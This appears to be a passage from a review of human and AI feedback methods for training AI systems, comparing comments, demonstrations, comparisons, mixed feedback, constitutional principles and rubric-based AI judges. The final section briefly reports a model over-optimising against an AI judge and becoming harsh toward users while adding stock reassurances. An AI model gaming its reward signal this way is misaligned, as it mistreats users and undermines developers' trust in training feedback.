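As roughly estimated from the average times, collecting 5,000 comparisons would take about 85 hours, and adding 5,000 comments would take another 253. Annotators could make nearly 20,000 comparisons in the same total time. The experiment didn't include a reward model trained on that many, but accuracy at predicting which summary people preferred was still rising with more comparisons, from 67.2% with 1,000 to 73.4% with 5,000. The combined result therefore shows that adding comments to a fixed number of comparisons helps, but not that writing them is a better use of an annotator's time than making more comparisons.

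Writing a comment also took 93% as long as writing a demonstration, which was an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens (words or parts of words).

### Learning from comments that models write

Later work makes it easier to learn from comments. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a model attempt a task, read a critique and try again. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts mostly improves the second. Users rarely want to write a critique before getting a good answer, so the researchers developed two methods for improving the first attempt.

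The first method, self-distillation, trains the model to give its revised answer straight away, without seeing the critique. Training weights each revised answer by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose a model solves a puzzle once in four tries, then all four times after reading critiques. The first attempts average 0.25, so each correct revision gets a weight of 0.75 and the model learns from it. If the revisions' own average of 1 were subtracted instead, each weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Imitation learning from language feedback is similar but copies only the chosen answers, and a version of it did worse in these experiments.

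The other method, feedback prediction, adds a second training task in which the model predicts the critique of its own answer. This helps most when success is rare. A model that solves one problem in a thousand needs roughly a thousand attempts to get a single reward, but it can learn from a critique of every failure.

The table gives results for first attempts, with no critique available. "Ordinary training" means reinforcement learning from rewards alone.

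| Task | Before training | Ordinary training | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, scored 1–10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were large on puzzles and small on mathematics. Self-distillation did worse when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the detail in the critiques mattered. The model being trained had 8 billion parameters, close to the size that had failed the word-removal test in 2023, so using comments no longer requires a very large model.

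Qwen3-235B, a model almost 30 times larger than the one in training, wrote all of these critiques. The results therefore show that a model can learn a lot from detailed criticism, but not what such criticism would cost if people wrote it, or whether annotators would write it as well. Some of the gain may also be knowledge passing from the larger model to the smaller one. Song and colleagues describe text feedback as cheaper than demonstrations, which is plausible for a long mathematical proof but was hardly true of the Reddit summaries.

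### What a comment adds to a choice

HelpSteer3 contains people's choices, scores and written explanations for the same pairs of responses. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, uses this data to estimate how many bits of information each adds. The researchers converted each explanation into 384 numbers with a small language model, then trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to predict which response most annotators preferred. One annotator's choice provided most of the available information, and the score and explanation added little.

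The design makes that result likely. The classifier predicts the majority of the annotators' choices, including the one it receives as input. If three annotators chose by tossing coins, each would still match the majority 75% of the time, so the choice would appear to provide 0.19 bits about a preference that doesn't exist. The classifier also receives the explanation last, after the choice that the text explains. A simple classifier may also miss much of what the text says, since the 384 numbers representing a comment can show that it is about accuracy without recording which fact was wrong. The finding is still consistent with the HelpSteer2-Preference experiment, where training on written justifications didn't help reward models pick the better response.

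Explanations were much more informative about preference strength. Given the annotator's choice, the text provided an estimated 0.892 bits about how strong the preference was. When the researchers shuffled the explanations among annotators, the estimate fell to −0.004, so the link is real. Its size is less certain, because the estimates for the four parts of the dataset, such as code and general questions, ranged from 0.716 to 0.861, all below the overall figure. The overall figure may be higher because the text also indicates which part a pair belongs to, and people may have stronger preferences in some parts than in others.

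However, a developer who only wants to know how strongly annotators preferred one response to another doesn't need written explanations. The annotators had already recorded this in their scores, and some may have just repeated in writing that one response was "much better".

The survey also claims that written feedback explains why annotators disagree, but its test of disagreement doesn't support this because the test used only the text of the responses, not the comments.

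### When the extra work pays

If the goal is to learn which responses people generally prefer, comparisons are the better use of annotators' time. If preference strength matters too, asking for it directly takes less time than asking for an explanation. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators estimated that stating a price to show how strong their preference was barely slowed them, whereas writing a comment took three times as long as making a comparison.

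Richer feedback is easier to justify when the developer wants to remove a particular kind of error. Wu and colleagues' result at equal annotation time is the best evidence for this, and the hallucination results also support it. Richer feedback is also useful when a model almost never produces a good output. Comparing two bad summaries shows only which is less bad, while a correction provides a good summary that the model might not have produced by itself.

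For short outputs, a correction is usually better than a comment. The two take about the same time, and a correction doesn't depend on how a model interprets the annotator's words. Even after selection, the rewritten Reddit summaries fixed the most important fault only 57% of the time, while the annotators' own summaries avoided it 74% of the time. Comments are more useful for long outputs such as reports or computer programs, where an expert may need a minute to identify a mistake and hours to repair it.

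## Can mixing, choosing or converting feedback types reduce the tradeoff?

Developers can use more than one type of feedback. An annotator who usually compares outputs could sometimes write an output instead, or write general rules for an AI system to apply. To decide when a richer type is worth its cost, developers need a common measure of how much information each type conveys.

### One formula for every type

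Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supplied the basis for such a measure by treating all feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the annotator sees both options. In a demonstration, the options are everything the annotator could have produced. A person who switches off a robot has chosen that over letting it carry on. In each case, the person chooses option c with probability

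$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

where r(c) is the reward of option c and the sum covers all the options. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Some options have no obvious reward, so the learner has to translate them into behaviour first. "Avoid the rug" stands for all the routes that miss the rug, and switching the robot off stands for the robot staying where it is. When the feedback is a comment on a summary, this translation is the hardest part, and the formula doesn't help with it. The learner also has to guess which options the person had in mind, and a wrong guess leads to the choice set misspecification described earlier.

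The formula gives the probability of any piece of feedback under any possible reward, so a learner can combine types by multiplying the probabilities. Nobody has to decide how many comparisons a demonstration is worth. But multiplying assumes the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is fixed. An annotator who picks a summary and then explains the choice has given overlapping evidence, and multiplying counts the overlap twice.

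### How much a demonstration can cost

A learner can use the same formula to calculate the information gain from each type of feedback before asking for it. Suppose an annotator has one of four equally likely goals, and there are four possible outputs. Each output matches a different goal and is worth 1 under that goal and 0 under the others. The annotator chooses among all four outputs when giving a demonstration, and between two that the learner has picked when giving a comparison.

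At β = 3, a demonstration matches the goal 87% of the time and yields 1.24 bits. When a comparison includes the right output, the answer is correct 95% of the time. But half of all comparisons don't include it, and their answers are random, so a comparison yields only 0.36 bits on average. A demonstration gives more information per minute if it takes less than 3.4 times as long as a comparison.

| β | Bits from a demonstration | Bits from a comparison | A demonstration pays if it costs less than |
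|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.24 | 0.36 | 3.4 comparisons |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.1 comparisons |

In the experiment by Scheurer and colleagues on Reddit posts, writing an ideal summary took 3.2 times as long as making a comparison. At that ratio, the demonstration in this example is worth the extra time for a careful annotator with β = 3, but not for one with β = 1. Annotators writing real summaries have far more than four options, so this example illustrates the calculation but doesn't establish whether demonstrations are worth the extra time for summaries.

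The limit also falls as the learner becomes more certain. After one demonstration at β = 3, the learner assigns 87% probability to one goal. A second demonstration would add 0.40 bits, while a comparison between the most likely output and another would add 0.21, so the demonstration is worth 1.9 comparisons. If a demonstration costs as much as three comparisons, it is better to collect one demonstration and then switch to comparisons.

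Jeon and colleagues found the same order in simulated grid worlds, where a learner could ask for either type and each request counted the same. Demonstrations were better early on, and comparisons were better later. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most candidate rewards, because each one implies that the route shown is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out more, which the paper also proves. Demonstrations show only the best behaviour, so they leave open which of two bad routes is worse.

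Choosing good questions may matter more than choosing the type of feedback. When Larian and colleagues selected both the environments and the questions, every feedback type led to a reward that worked perfectly in new grid worlds. Random questions did worse with every type. However, the selection method relied on a teacher who already knew the true reward, so a developer who is using feedback to discover the reward can't select questions this way.

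### Choosing when people make mistakes

Both of those studies assumed that people never err. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people with different values of β. They found that demonstrations conveyed the most information when β was high, but comparisons conveyed more when it was low, even though β was the same for both types.

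The four-output example never produces this reversal. As β approaches 0, the ratio of the information in a demonstration to that in a comparison falls only to 1.5. The reversal requires options that reveal little about the goal. Suppose we add ten bland outputs, each worth 0.5 whatever the goal is. An annotator who demonstrates may now produce a bland output, from which the learner gains nothing. At β = 3, a demonstration still yields slightly more information than a comparison (0.42 bits against 0.36), but at β = 1 it yields less (0.04 bits against 0.08). The comparison stays as informative as before because the learner can leave the bland outputs out of it. Writing a summary is probably more like this second example, since many safe, vague summaries would suit almost anyone.

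People may also be more reliable at one task than another. If an annotator in the original example has β = 1 when demonstrating and β = 3 when comparing, the demonstration provides 0.17 bits and the comparison provides 0.36. The comparison is then both easier to collect and more informative, so there is no tradeoff in this case.

The learner needs a good estimate of β to use any of this. If it assumes β = 3 when the true value is 1, then after one demonstration in the original example it will be 87% sure of the goal but right only 48% of the time. If it assumes β = 1 when the true value is 3, it will be only 48% sure of a conclusion that is right 87% of the time. This second mistake is less serious because the learner may ask more questions than it needs, but it won't commit to a goal too early. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise developers who are unsure of β to choose a lower value.

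They estimated β by giving people a known goal and measuring how far their choices departed from it. In a study with seven people, they made demonstrations difficult by using slippery controls. Estimating β for each feedback type, rather than assuming β = 1, improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which type to request. Estimating β also helped with some systematic errors. When simulated people neglected the future and overvalued intense moments, it cut the loss in performance from 0.37 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than random behaviour. It did not help with people who were too optimistic about the results of their actions.

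*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) included the cost of each question, which Ghosal and colleagues had left out. Its simulated robots had to finish a task without side effects such as breaking a vase. At each step, a robot weighed how informative a type of feedback had been, its cost and how likely the person was to provide it. The robot also somewhat favored types it had rarely tried. This method matched or beat several simpler ones, including always requesting the lowest-cost type and always requesting the one the person was most likely to give.

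The best order of feedback types depended on the task. Starting with demonstrations and then giving corrections worked better when a robot had to push a box, but the reverse order worked better when it had to avoid vases. This supports letting the learner choose the feedback type as it goes instead of fixing an order in advance. But the robots were given the effort each type required from the start, and the simulated people always answered accurately. The experiments therefore show how to use information about effort, but they don't measure how much effort each type takes.

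### Does mixing help?

As described earlier, adding comments to comparisons and adding comparisons to ratings both improved results for language models, but both also took more of the annotators' time. Mixing has been tested more broadly in simulated robotics, driving and games, where a program with access to the true reward can generate every type of feedback.

Metz and colleagues compared six types of feedback in ten such environments: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, and two kinds of description. A description scored a group of similar situations, and a descriptive preference identified the better of two groups. Other types matched or beat comparisons, and the two kinds of description usually did best. They were also less affected than ratings and comparisons when the researchers added errors. These results may not apply to people, because the program calculated each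 description by averaging true rewards over a group, whereas a person would have to understand what the situations in the group had in common before judging them.

To combine the six types, Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each and averaged the predictions. In HalfCheetah, a task with a running robot, the average did as well as the best single type. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than a typical single type, and sometimes worse. Giving less weight to uncertain models didn't reliably fix this. One likely reason is that the reward models had learned different things. Those trained on demonstrations often made predictions that had little relation to the true reward, even when they produced good behaviour, so averaging could weaken a signal that worked well alone.

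In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) fitted one reward model to all the feedback at once instead of averaging. Each type of feedback has its own formula for the probability of the feedback given the rewards, much as Jeon and colleagues proposed. In the formula for stops, for example, the probability that a person stops the system rises as its mistakes accumulate. They tested comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, separately and together.

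In one of their tests, the mixture pooled the samples from each feedback type. In the grid worlds, the combined model therefore learned from 385 samples, while the model trained on comparisons alone had 64. An advantage for mixing in that test could simply reflect more data. They also ran a fairer test in which every model had the same total number of samples, 256 in LunarLander (a spacecraft-landing game) and 64 in the other tasks. In the table, 100 is the performance of a system trained on the true reward and 0 is that of random behaviour.

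| Task | Best single type | Best pair | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 (demonstrations and ratings) | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 (demonstrations and ratings) | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 74.5 (comparisons) | 75.5 (comparisons and ratings) | 46.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging a jointed arm) | 99.8 (ratings or stops) | 99.8 (demonstrations and stops) | 99.8 |
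| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 100.0 (any type) | 100.0 (several pairs) | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 101.4 (demonstrations and ratings) | 112.4 |

Using all four types was no better than using the best one alone, and in two of the grid worlds it was much worse. With only 64 samples, each sample of a weak type takes the place of one from a stronger type. Almost every method worked in Acrobot and CartPole, so those results can't be used to compare them. In LunarLander, the full mixture did almost as well as demonstrations and far better than the other single types, so it may be a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know which type is best.

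The best pairs look more promising, especially demonstrations with ratings. Demonstrations show good behaviour, and ratings can cover situations that a good demonstrator would never enter. But picking the best of six pairs after seeing the results biases the comparison with the four single types in favour of pairs. Baur and colleagues also searched for the best way to divide the samples in each mixture, testing over a hundred settings against the true performance. Developers using RLHF can't run this search because they have no true reward to test against.

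Neither study measured human effort. Both used programs to generate feedback and counted a demonstration and a comparison as one sample each. If a demonstration took a person ten times as long as a comparison, the same number of samples would take ten times the work.

### Writing the rules once

Conversion saves more human time. People write general principles describing what they want, and an AI judge uses them to label as many outputs as the developers need. The principles can be rich, and each label takes almost no human time.

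Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote 16 short principles for training a chatbot to be harmless. A language model criticised and revised its own answers using these principles, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. A model then judged which of two answers better fitted a randomly chosen principle. This produced about 183,000 comparisons for training a reward model. At a minute each, people would have needed about 3,000 hours to make that many. The researchers still used about 135,000 human comparisons to teach the model to be helpful, so the principles replaced only part of the human feedback.

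General principles leave many cases open, and the judge then relies on what it learned in training. Rubrics reduce this problem by listing what a good answer to a particular question should contain. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI's test of medical advice, 262 physicians wrote about 48,600 criteria for 5,000 conversations. At nearly ten criteria per conversation, rubrics take a lot of work to write. But a rubric can be used to score any number of answers to the same question, while a comparison covers only two. Reinforcement learning generates many answers to each prompt, so the work of writing a rubric is spread across all of them.

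Rubrics can also make the judge's scores more useful for training. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained one model on scores that a judge gave using a rubric, and another on overall ratings from the same kind of judge. The rubric method achieved a relative improvement of up to 31% over the other on HealthBench. Language models wrote the rubrics, guided by reference answers, so even writing them needn't take much human time.

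*Diverse AI Feedback for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) chooses the type of feedback according to how uncertain the task is. An AI system supplies critiques for tasks with low uncertainty, rewritten answers for medium uncertainty and comparisons for high uncertainty. This mixture beat single types of feedback in question answering, dialogue and summarisation. Using comparisons for the most uncertain tasks makes sense if a judge can often tell which answer to a hard question is better without being able to write a good one. Because an AI system gave all the feedback, the choice of type depends on what helps the model being trained rather than what saves annotators' time.

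### Whose mistakes does the system learn?

The main objection to conversion is that it replaces the annotators' errors with the judge's, which may be harder to remove. Suppose annotators are right 75% of the time and err independently. A majority vote of three will be right 84% of the time, and a majority vote of five 90%. A judge that always misjudges the same 15% of cases will be right 85% of the time, however many times we query it. Reinforcement learning makes this worse by pushing the system towards outputs that the judge overrates. Bai and colleagues saw this when they trained for too long. Their chatbot became harsh with some users and added stock reassurances to its answers.

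Defenders of AI judges can reply that human annotators share biases too, such as a liking for flattery, and that more votes won't remove those either. A good judge can also be about as reliable as an expert. In five of seven subject areas on HealthBench, GPT-4.1 matched physicians' judgments about whether answers met the criteria better than the average physician did. When a judge keeps making the same mistake, developers can sometimes correct it everywhere by changing one sentence in its instructions. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of their principles to discourage overreaction and also made the labels less extreme.

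This reply works only for errors that people notice, so they have to use some of the time that conversion saves to check the judge. If a judge is right about 85% of the time, people can estimate its accuracy to within three percentage points by checking only about 550 randomly chosen labels. But that estimate applies only to the kind of outputs they checked, so they have to draw new samples as training changes the system's outputs, particularly from the outputs that the judge scores highest.
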